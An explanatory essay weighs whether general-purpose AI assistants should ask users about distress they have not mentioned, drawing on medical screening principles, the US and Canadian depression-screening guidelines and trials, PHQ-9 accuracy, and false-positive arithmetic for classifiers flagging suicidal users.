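# Should general-purpose AI assistants ask users about distress they have not mentioned?

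## What would it mean for an assistant to screen its users?

A general-purpose AI assistant is a chatbot built for any task, unlike a therapy app or an AI companion. People use it for code, letters, recipes and homework. Some of them are depressed or thinking of suicide, and their requests may not mention it. Doctors have long faced the question of whether to look for and ask about problems their patients haven't mentioned, and the same question now applies to AI assistants. Doctors call looking for such problems "screening", a word that has a narrower meaning in medicine than in ordinary speech.

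Three users write to an assistant. The first asks for a spreadsheet formula that totals a column by month, and the message contains no sign of how they feel. The second wants help with broken code and adds that their boss will fire them unless it works. This example comes from *Claude's Constitution* (2026) by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. The third mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question whose answer could be useful to someone who intends to harm themselves but also has innocent uses.

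A cue is something in a conversation that raises the chance that the user is in distress, though the user has not said so. The spreadsheet request contains no cue. The remark about the boss is a weak cue, since people often talk that way about a deadline when they are only in a hurry. The lost job followed by that particular question is a strong cue, although either would be weak alone. "Distress the user did not raise" covers all three people, because none of them has mentioned feeling low or asked for anything except help with a task. It is still useful to distinguish them, because a good argument for saying something to the person who lost a job may be a very weak one for questioning the person with the spreadsheet.

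### What counts as screening

*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), the World Health Organization's classic account, uses a 1951 American commission's definition of screening as the provisional identification of unrecognised disease by tests that staff can apply quickly. The test sorts people who seem well into those who probably have the disease and those who probably do not. It does not provide a diagnosis, so a doctor has to examine those who test positive. Questionnaires count as tests. Unrecognised disease includes illness that already causes symptoms, so the definition covers a person who has felt hopeless for months and told no one.

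Guideline writers on depression define screening more strictly. Lang, Colquhoun and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period*, require an instrument, usually a questionnaire or a small set of questions, that everyone in a given setting receives whether or not they have symptoms. They also require a cut-off score, fixed in advance, for further assessment. *Screening for depression in women during pregnancy or the first year postpartum*, the plan for an evidence review behind Canadian guidance, counts even a single question as an instrument if it has a preset cut-off.

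Opportunistic screening means screening people when they come for some other reason. *Opportunistic genomic screening. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* (de Wert, Dondorp and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of general practitioners who routinely check the blood pressure of patients who came about something else. Opportunistic screening reaches only the people who happen to turn up, whereas an organised programme invites everyone in a target population. An assistant that asked every user about their mood, including those who wanted help with a spreadsheet, would be screening opportunistically on a very large scale.

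An assistant could screen its users without asking them anything. De Wert and colleagues point out that opportunistic screening sometimes means analyzing more widely the material a doctor already has. A radiologist can look for thinning bones on a scan that another doctor ordered for a different complaint. The equivalent for an assistant is silent detection, in which software estimates a user's mental state from messages typed for some other purpose and does not tell the user.

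A doctor is screening when they ask every patient the same question and have decided beforehand which answers lead to which action. Lang and colleagues would call it ordinary care when a doctor asks "how have you been?", weighs the answer together with everything else known about the patient, and then decides what to do. This would be true even if the question came straight from a depression questionnaire. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Recommendations on screening adults for depression with a screening tool* (2025) can therefore advise against giving every adult a questionnaire while urging clinicians to ask about mental health regularly.

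Cue-based inquiry is asking about wellbeing only after a cue has appeared. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises health workers to stay alert and to consider asking about depression when they suspect it, particularly in people with a past history of it or a disabling long-term illness. For patients with a chronic physical condition, it suggests asking whether they have often felt down or hopeless in the past month, and whether they have often had little interest or pleasure in doing things. *Longitudinal Relationship Between Pain and Depression in People With Inflammatory Arthritis* reproduces both questions. A yes to either leads to a fuller assessment by someone competent to make one. Real practice can therefore combine cue-based inquiry with screening, since health workers ask the questions when they suspect depression but follow a fixed rule in responding to the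 answers.

Software makes it harder to distinguish screening from responding to cues. Suppose a company runs a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) over every conversation and shows a wellbeing message whenever the score passes a threshold. This has the features of screening, because the classifier tests every user and the company set both the threshold and the action in advance. But few users would ever see the message, and the company might well describe the arrangement as responding to cues.

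Gunnarson, Kapeller and Zeiler (2021), in *Ethico-Political Aspects of Conceptualizing Screening*, describe a similar relabelling in English hospitals. From 2013, staff asked every patient over 75 about their memory if an unplanned stay lasted more than 72 hours. The UK's National Screening Committee does not recommend screening for dementia, and the hospital scheme was officially called "case-finding". Gunnarson and colleagues classify it as opportunistic screening and argue that renaming a practice should not exempt it from ethical scrutiny.

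An assistant that considers the whole conversation before deciding whether a remark would be apt is closer to the doctor, but its position isn't quite the same. The same model, with the same habits, talks to every user, so what looks like judgement in one chat amounts to a policy across all of them.

### What the assistant could do

Asking is only one of the things an assistant could do. The table ranks them roughly by intrusiveness, meaning how far each goes beyond the user's task, with examples based on the programmer with the threatening boss.

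| Act | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Silent detection | Software estimates how distressed the programmer is, and the programmer never learns of it |
| A change of tone | The reply fixes the code in calmer, warmer language and does not mention the stress |
| Acknowledging stress | The reply says that this sounds like a lot of pressure, then fixes the code |
| An open question | The assistant asks how the programmer is holding up |
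| A questionnaire | The assistant puts a fixed set of questions and adds up a score |
| A helpline referral | The assistant gives the number or link of a crisis service |
| Alerting another person | The company's staff, a relative or the emergency services hear about the conversation |

People could reasonably dispute this order. Silent detection comes first because it interrupts nothing, but anyone who cares mainly about privacy would put it much lower, because users can't refuse an analysis they haven't been told about the way they can ignore a question. A helpline number implies a conclusion about the user, though it might seem milder than a questionnaire because it takes only a second to scroll past. The programmer would probably find being offered one absurd, but the person who lost a job might not. Alerting someone else belongs last on almost any view, since the user no longer controls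 what happens.

The stronger acts usually depend on the milder ones, because a cue has to be detected before an assistant can respond to it. Most of these acts can occur without screening. For example, an assistant can offer a sympathetic sentence to one stressed programmer without applying a cut-off or planning to treat every user the same way.

### The conditions for a screening programme

Wilson and Jungner listed ten principles for deciding whether to look for a disease in people who have not complained of it. More than fifty years later, WHO's *Screening. When is it appropriate and how can we get it right?* (2020) still calls them the gold standard. In plain words:

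1. The condition is an important health problem.
2. It has an accepted treatment.
3. People who test positive can actually get a diagnosis and treatment.
4. The illness has a hidden or early stage that someone could recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The people who would take the test find it acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the illness develops from that early stage.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
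9. The cost of finding and treating cases is in proportion to health spending as a whole.
10. The search is a continuing process and not a single campaign.

Depression meets some of these criteria wherever the test takes place. It is serious, has effective treatments, and often produces symptoms before anyone recognises it. Wilson and Jungner thought treatment was perhaps the most important criterion, and they required that treating people earlier than usual improve their prospects. If it does not, they wrote, alerting a person to the condition may do harm. Only trials can settle whether earlier treatment helps people with depression, and the answer would apply to both clinics and assistants.

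Other principles look much harder for a chatbot to meet, most obviously access to diagnosis and treatment. A clinic that hands out a questionnaire has a clinician on the premises, while an assistant can offer a link but often cannot tell what services exist where the user lives. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for health ministries, calls a test "unethical" if it has no defined pathway of care behind it, because nothing guarantees that diagnosis and treatment will follow an abnormal result.

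The validity of the test is also uncertain. Researchers developed depression questionnaires with patients in clinics, who knew they were filling in a health form. An estimate based on someone's requests for code is a different test and needs its own validation. On acceptability, Gunnarson and colleagues note that patients who came about another illness may be unprepared for a test. Those patients had at least gone to see a health professional, unlike the person with the spreadsheet.

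A screener must also decide whom to treat. Wilson and Jungner observed that many bodily measurements, such as blood pressure, vary continuously across a population, with no gap between the healthy and the ill. The ill are at one extreme, and the "border-line" group next to them can be far larger. Wilson and Jungner saw no case for alerting border-line people until trials had shown that treatment helps them. Ordinary unhappiness plausibly shades into depression in the same way. If the programmer's remark about an angry boss is a sign of distress at all, the programmer more likely belongs in the border-line group than at the extreme.

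Asking one more question costs an assistant's maker almost nothing, but dealing with the answers costs clinics and helplines money, which the maker does not ordinarily cover. De Wert and colleagues describe the same pattern in genetics, where an extra analysis of existing data is relatively cheap but the confirmation and counselling that follow can be expensive. An assistant can easily keep screening users over time, perhaps too easily, since the same user may come back several times a day.

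Gunnarson and colleagues argue that this list does not transfer directly from organised public programmes to opportunistic screening or to case-finding, by which they mean a clinician's choice to test a particular patient. They think strict criteria would leave little room for the clinician's judgement, so they want separate criteria for each practice, but they do not propose any. Ranson and colleagues, whose paper they discuss, do apply the standard criteria to case-finding.

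De Wert and colleagues give a good reason for keeping the core of the list, based on an old argument by Cochrane and Holland. When a patient asks for help, a doctor does the best that medicine allows and is not to blame for gaps in medical knowledge. But a doctor who screens people uninvited should have conclusive evidence that screening changes the course of the disease for a good share of them. De Wert and colleagues infer a duty to show that benefits clearly outweigh harms and to get explicit consent.

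That argument applies fully to the spreadsheet user, who gave no reason for anyone to check, but much less to the user who lost a job. That person did not ask for help with distress either, but the conversation contains what doctors call an indication, a reason to check this person in particular.

### The PHQ-9 and the measures of accuracy

The PHQ-9 is a common depression questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested it on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics. Its nine questions correspond to the nine symptoms in the standard American definition of depression, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep and tiredness. Patients rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total between 0 and 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and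 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. Because one question covers thoughts of death or self-harm, an assistant that offered the full questionnaire would be asking about suicide whether or not anything in the conversation had suggested it.

The PHQ-9 measures depression, which is narrower than distress. A person can be frantic about a job without being depressed, or be in sudden danger after a terrible day without having had symptoms during the two weeks the questionnaire covers.

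Any such test produces four groups of people. True positives (TP) have the condition and the test flags them. False negatives (FN) have it and the test misses them. False positives (FP) do not have it and the test flags them anyway. True negatives (TN) do not have it and the test leaves them alone. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity, the share of affected people whom the test flags = TP / (TP + FN)
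- Specificity, the share of unaffected people whom it leaves unflagged = TN / (TN + FP)
- Base rate, the share of the tested group who have the condition = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition = TP / (TP + FP)

Lowering the cut-off on a questionnaire, or the threshold on a classifier, increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, so it catches more of the people who are ill and also flags more of those who are not. Whoever sets the cut-off decides whether to miss more people who are ill or wrongly flag more people who are not.

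Positive predictive value also depends on who takes the test. Written in terms of the other three measures, it is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the fraction of the whole group who are ill and flagged. The denominator adds the fraction who are well and flagged. When the condition is rare, the well vastly outnumber the ill, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than true ones. A positive result from the same test is therefore less trustworthy in a group with a low base rate, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Cues matter for a statistical reason as well as a human one, because users who have shown a strong cue have a higher base rate than users in general.

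The yield of screening is the number of people in need it finds who would otherwise have been missed. Wilson and Jungner count only those who also reach treatment. If an assistant correctly identifies depression in a user whose doctor already treats them for it, that user adds nothing to the yield.

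## Does asking every patient about depression improve health?

Two national panels have answered this question recently, and they disagree. In June 2023 the American panel recommended that doctors screen every adult for depression. In October 2025 the Canadian panel recommended against screening with a questionnaire and a cut-off score. Both recommendations cover adults in ordinary medical care who have no diagnosis and show no obvious signs of depression. Both panels also think that depression is serious and that treatment works. They disagree about which trials count as evidence about screening, and about what doctors should do while that evidence is limited.

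The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) gives depression screening a B grade because the panel is moderately certain that it has a moderate benefit. In *Recommendation on screening adults for depression using a screening tool*, Lang, Gray and LeBlanc (2025) call the Canadian recommendation strong but the certainty of the evidence behind it very low, a combination that seems odd and needs some explanation.

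### The American evidence

O'Connor, Perdue and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence for the American panel in *Depression and Suicide Risk Screening*. They found 17 trials of screening programmes, with 18,437 participants, and pooled eight of them for their main result. About six months after the trial started or the participant gave birth, the odds of being depressed or having substantial symptoms were 40% lower in the groups that got a screening programme (odds ratio 0.60).

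The total combines very different results, so here they are by type of patient. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

| Patients | Trials | People | Odds ratio for depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| General adults | 1 | 218 | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.21) |
| Older adults | 1 | 206 | 0.70 (0.38 to 1.26) |
| Pregnant women | 1 | 618 | 0.80 (0.48 to 1.35) |
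| Women who had recently given birth | 5 | 9,202 | 0.54 (0.40 to 0.73) |
| All | 8 | 10,244 | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.73) |

Nine in ten participants in the studies behind the main estimate were new mothers. The only trial in the general adult population had 218 participants, and its confidence interval was wide enough to include no effect.

In three trials with 1,396 general adult patients, the odds of recovery among people who already had symptoms at the start were about 50% higher with a screening programme. But when O'Connor and colleagues pooled nine studies that tracked average symptom scores, they found no clear improvement.

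Most of these programmes did more than screen patients. Depending on the trial, they also gave clinics training in managing depression, help with referrals, or staff to follow patients up. Wells and colleagues (2000), for instance, tested the effect of introducing quality-improvement programmes for depression across managed-care clinics. O'Connor and colleagues concede that these extras make it hard to isolate the effect of screening.

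### What counts as a trial of screening

Brett Thombs, a researcher in the psychiatry department at McGill University, has made this objection for more than a decade. In 2014 he and his colleagues argued that no randomised trial supported the American guideline of the time.

Suppose one clinic screens its patients and gives the depressed ones free therapy, while another clinic does neither. If the first clinic's patients end up happier, the therapy could explain the whole difference. It might have helped just as much if the patients had mentioned their depression themselves or a doctor had noticed it without screening.

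Beck, Hamel and colleagues (2022), in *Screening for depression among the general adult population*, did the review for the Canadian panel and accepted only trials that met three conditions:

- Researchers assigned people to screening or no screening before anyone took the test.
- No more than a fifth of the participants had known depression. Such patients add nothing to the yield of screening, so any improvement in them reflects better treatment.
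- Depressed people in both groups could get the same care, however they came to a doctor's attention.

Only four of the 17 American trials had an unscreened control group. In the other 13, everyone filled in the questionnaire, but only the doctors in the intervention group saw the results. Most of the American trials also enrolled people who had already screened positive, according to the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Guideline on instrument-based screening for depression in adults* (2025), a record of outside reviewers' comments and the panel's replies.

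The Canadian panel kept one of the four studies and excluded the other three. Williams and colleagues (1999) had asked their control patients whether they had felt depressed or sad for much of the past year, which is itself a screening question. The Post-Up study of mothers at Dutch child-health clinics was not randomised. MacArthur and colleagues (2002) had redesigned all postnatal care for one group, so those women got help that the others could not. Excluding the Williams trial hardly biased the result against screening, since by the panel's account that trial found no consistent benefit.

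Thombs was a member of the Canadian panel when it began this guideline. According to the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, he declared an intellectual interest, later left the panel, and stayed on as an expert adviser who had no vote and took no part in discussing the recommendation. His standards shaped the review, but whether their logic is sound doesn't depend on who proposed them.

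### The three trials Canada accepted

Beck and colleagues examined 253 papers in full and were left with three trials, all of them in fairly unusual groups of patients.

Kronish and colleagues (2020) studied 1,500 adults in the United States who had survived a heart attack or a similar heart emergency in the previous 2 to 12 months. They screened 501 with the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts, and notified the doctors of those who scored 10 or more. Another 500 got their usual care and could seek screening or treatment at their own expense. Beck and colleagues left out a third group, whose members also got treatment through the trial.

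After 18 months, the change in quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that combines length and quality of life, was the same in both groups. Depression scores were 0.06 standard deviations lower with screening, a tiny difference, and the confidence interval ran from 0.18 lower to 0.07 higher. Beck and colleagues have moderate certainty in this result. They lowered their rating only because heart patients are not typical adults, although about half of the patients the researchers approached had also declined to take part.

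Mallen and colleagues (2017) ran the trial that looks most like opportunistic screening. They randomised whole practices and studied British patients aged 45 or over who had come to their general practitioner about osteoarthritis. In one group, the computer prompted the doctor to ask two questions about depression, two about anxiety and one about pain, while in the other it prompted only the pain question.

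The analysis covered 1,412 patients. After a year, patients in the screening practices had slightly worse depression scores (0.10 standard deviations higher), but chance could easily explain the difference. Their physical health was measurably worse at six months, though not at three or twelve. So many screened patients dropped out of the study that Beck and colleagues had very little confidence in these results. Still, doctors in the screening practices had also received brief training on managing depression, which should have helped their patients if it had any effect.

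Only the third trial favoured screening. Leung and colleagues (2011) randomised 462 mothers of two-month-old babies at health centres in Hong Kong. Nurses assessed all of them in the usual way, and half also filled in the Edinburgh scale, a ten-question depression questionnaire for new mothers. The centres offered counselling or psychiatric care to anyone in either group who seemed depressed. Staff identified 73 women as probably depressed in the screened group and 14 in the other group. Four months later, women in the screened group were 41% less likely to score as depressed.

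That would be an excellent result if it held up. But no one interviewed the women to confirm that they were depressed, at the start or at the end. The researchers also reported as secondary the outcome they had registered as primary. Counselling was the main treatment on offer, yet the benefit per woman treated was far larger than trials of counselling usually find, which is a reason to doubt the result. By the trial's figures, centres would have to screen 11 women to prevent one case, or 25 after allowing for how often the questionnaire is wrong.

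This is also the only trial that both national reviews rely on for a comparison with unscreened patients. The previous Canadian review had wrongly excluded it. Beck and colleagues found it when they rechecked that review's excluded studies, and a clinical expert had also suggested it. Lang and colleagues considered the trial in their 2022 guideline on pregnancy and the year after birth, and still conditionally recommended against screening. Three of the other guidelines they compared recommend screening all women during this period, but none of the three bases this on direct evidence of benefit.

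### The reply from those who favour screening

The American panel recommends screening with a system in place to diagnose and treat the people who score high. On this view, a trial of screening plus care tests what doctors would actually do, since nobody recommends handing out a questionnaire and doing nothing with the answers.

Brandon Hey of the Mental Health Commission of Canada wrote to the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care that a questionnaire directs people to treatment but does not treat them, so it is no surprise that symptoms don't change when people only fill one in. The task force replied that it agreed that follow-up matters, and for that reason it had required the screened and unscreened groups in a trial to have the same access to it. If screening works by steering people to care, a screened group should still do better when both groups can get the same care.

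That answer seems right, but it assumes that decent care is available to steer people towards. In the Kronish comparison, the care was whatever patients and their doctors could arrange for themselves. *Depression Following Acute Coronary Syndrome*, a review for heart specialists, offers this as one explanation of the null result. It explains the result only partly, since the trial's third group did get treatment and the trial as a whole still found no gain in quality-adjusted life-years or depression-free days. The American Heart Association still recommends regular screening of heart patients.

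The American panel also relies on indirect evidence, which O'Connor and colleagues consider more convincing than the screening trials. Doctors identify only about half of patients with major depression. Short questionnaires identify most of the rest, but also flag many patients who don't have it. Hundreds of trials show that psychotherapy and antidepressants reduce symptoms. Together, these findings suggest that screening should help, even though no one has run the ideal trial. That trial gets harder to run every year because, as screening becomes routine, fewer unscreened patients are left for comparison.

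The weakest step in that reasoning is applying results from treatment trials to people found by screening. These people did not seek help. Their symptoms may be milder or already improving, and they may not want the treatment a doctor offers.

A better argument on the American side is that a trial that randomises people before testing them averages its result over everyone, including the large majority who were never depressed. Suppose that 11% of patients are depressed, screening finds them all, no doctor would have spotted them otherwise, and they all get psychotherapy. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that psychotherapy has an effect of 0.42 standard deviations in primary care patients. Averaged over the whole group, that comes to about 0.05. Kronish and colleagues measured 0.06, with zero well inside the interval.

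This arithmetic is rough because the spread of scores differs between groups. But it means that we cannot tell from the best trial in the Canadian review whether the programme was useless or worked about as well as anyone could hope. The result rules out a large average benefit, but the few depressed people in the trial may have benefited.

### A German trial of telling people their results

One way round the problem is to randomise only people who score high. Löwe and colleagues (2024) did this in the GET.FEEDBACK.GP trial, at 64 general practices in Germany. While waiting to see the doctor, 8,129 patients completed the PHQ-9 electronically. The researchers then randomised 1,027 patients who scored 10 or more and had no current diagnosis of depression.

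*Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*, a 2026 economic study of the same trial, describes what each group received. Staff handed over closed envelopes just before the consultation. In the control group, the patient received a thank-you letter and the doctor received a note that the patient was in a study. In the second group, the doctor received the positive result and advice on further assessment and treatment, while the patient again received only a thank-you letter. In the third group, patients also received their own result, information about depression, contact details for help and a suggestion to bring it up with the doctor.

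After six months, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by 4.15 points in the control group, 4.19 when only the doctor was told the result, and 4.91 when both doctor and patient were told. Telling the doctor alone made no visible difference. Scores fell 0.77 points more when both were told than in the control group, with a confidence interval from 1.60 points in favour of feedback to 0.07 against. Telling patients directly may have a small benefit, but the trial did not establish one.

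In an earlier German trial, DEPSCREEN-INFO, written feedback to patients with coronary heart disease reduced the severity of their depression after six months, according to *Patient involvement in developing a patient-targeted feedback intervention after depression screening*. The researchers suspected that knowing the screening result had prompted patients to manage their depression actively. GET.FEEDBACK.GP tested whether this benefit would carry over to general practice, and on the whole it didn't.

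Thombs's conditions would also exclude GET.FEEDBACK.GP, since everyone in it took the questionnaire before randomisation. But an advocate of screening can't easily dismiss it on those grounds, because it has the same basic design as 13 of the 17 trials in the American review, without the extra services. It appeared after that review finished its search. Peter Roy-Byrne, a psychiatrist at the University of Washington, concludes that any benefit depends on what follows a positive result: the doctor's skill, the time available and access to specialists.

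The control group improved by more than four points, although neither they nor their doctors had heard the result. People who fill in a questionnaire at a low point tend to score better later, whatever anyone does. If the maker of an AI assistant asked users about their mood and checked on those who reported low mood six months later, it would probably see an improvement even if asking had done nothing. It would need a control group to tell whether asking had helped.

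### Deciding on weak evidence

The Canadian panel could have said that it didn't know whether such screening helps. Its reviewers disagreed even on how much evidence there was. In the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's record, one calls it "very limited" and another "very strong". The panel explains its strong recommendation by placing the burden of proof on new services. It recommends strongly against a new service when the service would certainly use up important resources and its benefits are either unproven or depend on what the panel calls "substantial speculation about chains of events".

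The panel thinks screening every adult fits that rule because it would certainly produce false positives and take up staff time. Canadians already struggle to get mental health care, and when clinicians spend time on people who turn out to be well, they have less time for patients with known problems.

The US Preventive Services Task Force does not consider a service's cost when making recommendations. It is also willing to infer that screening helps from evidence that the test is accurate and the treatment works. So the US and Canadian panels could agree about every trial and still reach different verdicts. The Canadian rule is close to the one de Wert and colleagues apply to genetics, under which a doctor who looks for illness without being asked should be able to show that looking helps.

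Like the Canadian panel, the UK National Screening Committee recommends against routine screening for depression, both in the whole population and in subgroups. The reason given in a 2014 report for the committee, summarised by Beck and colleagues, was that questionnaires are not accurate enough for general use and would wrongly label many people as depressed. The Canadian panel still listed this policy as the British position in October 2025.

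The three countries' panels also disagree about screening for conditions other than depression. *Consistency and sources of divergence in recommendations on screening with questionnaires* compares what they had said by 2016 about using questionnaires to screen for health problems that people already have. The British committee had recommended against screening in all eight of its recommendations, and the Canadian panel in all three of its own. The American panel had recommended screening four times, found the evidence insufficient seven times, and never recommended against it. A claim that "experts recommend" screening for depression may therefore reflect the view of only one country's panel.

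### Screening for suicide risk

Even the American panel does not recommend that doctors screen everyone for suicide risk. It gives such screening an "I", for insufficient evidence, because it can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

According to the US Preventive Services Task Force, 83% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care clinician in the year before, but only 24% had any mental health diagnosis in their records in the month before death. Asking about depression at one of these visits might reach some of the people without a diagnosis.

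O'Connor and colleagues found only one trial of screening for suicide risk. Crawford and colleagues (2011) took 443 British primary care patients who had already screened positive for depression and screened some of them for suicide risk. Two weeks later, the groups did not differ significantly in suicidal thoughts, and there had been one suicide attempt in the trial. A trial this small and short provides almost no evidence about whether screening saves lives. The accuracy of the screening tests has also been studied very little. O'Connor and colleagues found three accuracy studies, each of a different instrument. One included only 3 people at risk, and another only 12.

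Another problem is what to offer people who say yes. Simon and colleagues (2022) randomised 18,882 American adults whose answers to the PHQ-9's question on self-harm suggested a raised risk of suicide. Adding a care management programme to their usual care did not reduce suicide attempts. Adding a brief online course in coping skills was associated with a 29% higher rate of attempts (confidence interval 2% to 64%). This is one result from one trial, and the comparison group had access to ordinary mental health care. It is still a reason to doubt that a little online help is always harmless, which matters here because online help is what software can most easily provide.

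The American panel found "insufficient" evidence on screening for suicide risk in patients who show no signs of it, so it leaves the decision to doctors rather than advising them to avoid the subject.

### When something suggests a problem

All of this concerns patients who show no signs of depression, and the disagreement mostly disappears once they do. The Canadian recommendation does not apply to anyone whose clinician suspects depression, or who has had it before. The American panel tells clinicians to know the signs of depression and suicide risk, listen to patients, and make sure that those who need help get it.

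In its draft, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care told clinicians only to be vigilant. Marija Padjen of the Canadian Mental Health Association's Ontario division objected that the text seemed to leave it to depressed people to speak up, which many of them don't feel comfortable doing. In response, the task force rewrote the line to say that clinicians should ask patients about their wellbeing, watch for signs of depression, and look further into the symptoms of anyone who has them.

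## How many people would be flagged, and how many of them wrongly?

Most patients who screen positive on the PHQ-9 are not depressed. The Canadian Task Force's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of individual patients' data to estimate what happens when 100 adults take the questionnaire with the usual cut-off of 10:

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 10 or more | 9 | 13 |
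| Scores below 10 | 2 | 76 |

The questionnaire flags 22 people and 9 of them are depressed, so its positive predictive value is 41%. It correctly flags 9 of the 11 people with depression (a sensitivity of 82%) and correctly clears 76 of the 89 without it (a specificity of 85%). Most of the people flagged are still not depressed, because people without depression outnumber people with it by eight to one. Wrongly flagging 15% of the 89 gives 13 false positives, compared with 9 true positives.

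Some of the 13 false positives may still be distressed. A score of 10 requires at least four symptoms, and some of these people are presumably grieving, ill or sleeping badly. A doctor looking for depression would count them as errors, but an assistant looking for distress in general might count some of them as successes. If doctors already recognise about half of their depressed patients, as O'Connor and colleagues report, only four or five of the 9 true positives are new cases, compared with 13 false positives.

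With the same sensitivity and specificity, only 23% of the questionnaire's positive results would be right in a group where 5% of people were depressed, compared with 71% in a group where 30% were. So a positive result is more likely to be right when it follows a cue.

### A million users of an assistant

Suicidal planning is much rarer than depression, so the same arithmetic gives harsher results. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post by the company behind the assistant ChatGPT, estimates that 0.15% of the people who use it in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people in every million. Suppose that a classifier looks for them and has a sensitivity of 90%:

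| Specificity | Flags that are right | Flags that are wrong | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

At a specificity of 99%, which would be excellent for a questionnaire, seven out of eight flags would be wrong. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make most of the flags right. A classifier only as accurate as the PHQ-9 would wrongly flag about 146,000 people per million, and fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be right.

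The table also overstates performance, because it holds sensitivity at 90% throughout. A real classifier with a stricter threshold would miss more than 150 of the 1,500. In a footnote about precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

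The accuracy figures in the table are illustrative. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the estimate, scores whether the model's replies in difficult conversations broke company policy. It does not report how often the company's software detects a suicidal user or flags someone who isn't suicidal.

If 0.15% is simply the share of users whom OpenAI's software flagged, then the software wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of users, and its weekly specificity was at least about 99.85%. This rough limit is a guess, because the post doesn't explain how the company got from flags to an estimate. It would also apply only to explicit talk of suicide, which should be the easiest kind of distress to recognise.

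According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. A classifier with a specificity of 99% would wrongly flag about 9 million more. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in how it measures something so rare can have a large effect.

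More importantly, the 0.15% includes only people who raised the matter explicitly. The company also reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, but that figure counts messages rather than people, so it can't be used to work out how many users feel suicidal and only hint at it. No figure of this kind can count people who give no sign at all, so the rate of unspoken distress among users is unknown.

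The share of users in distress is probably well above 0.15% if distress includes ordinary depression. A higher base rate makes each flag more likely to be right, but the evidence in each conversation is also weaker, which makes it less likely. Suppose that 5% of users are depressed, and that a classifier reading their requests for code and recipes catches 40% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Per million users, it would flag 20,000 people rightly and 95,000 wrongly, and would miss 30,000. About 17% of its flags would be right, close to the 12% in the suicide example. These numbers are invented, but the drop in accuracy is plausible, since Transluce, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut cases.

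### Checking the same people every week

A clinic might hand out a questionnaire once a year, but an assistant can check the same user every week, which creates more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users each week, and each week is independent of the others, 41% of unaffected users would get at least one false flag within a year (1 − 0.99^52). With a weekly false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the figure would be 5%.

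False flags aren't really independent from week to week. A crime novelist, a nurse who treats overdoses or someone with a bleak sense of humour may set off the classifier repeatedly, while most people never do. In that case, fewer than 41% of users would get a false flag, but there would still be about one false flag for every two users each year, and people like the novelist would get far more of them than most users.

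Repeated checks also help find people in distress. Someone who stays depressed for two months would be checked about eight times. Even if the classifier caught only 30% of depressed users in any one week, it would flag 94% of them at least once in those eight weeks, again assuming the weekly results are independent. This is an advantage over a yearly appointment. But repeated checks don't help find people who never show signs of distress, because the classifier has nothing to detect in any week.

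### How well can anyone predict suicide?

An assistant that alerts someone else about a user is in effect predicting that the user may come to harm. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Predictions had not improved over that period. Few of the studies had looked at several risk factors together, so the review recommended a move to machine-learning algorithms.

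*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models scored 0.80 or higher for overall classification. But for most models that predicted death by suicide, 1% or fewer of the patients flagged actually died that way.

A model can rank patients by suicide risk well and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, because suicide attempts are rare. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a model built on American health records. When one visit was followed by a suicide attempt and another was not, the model gives the first a higher risk score about 85% of the time. Among visits to mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts. Yet about 19 out of 20 patients in that top group did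 not attempt suicide within 90 days; 5.4% did, and 0.26% died by suicide.

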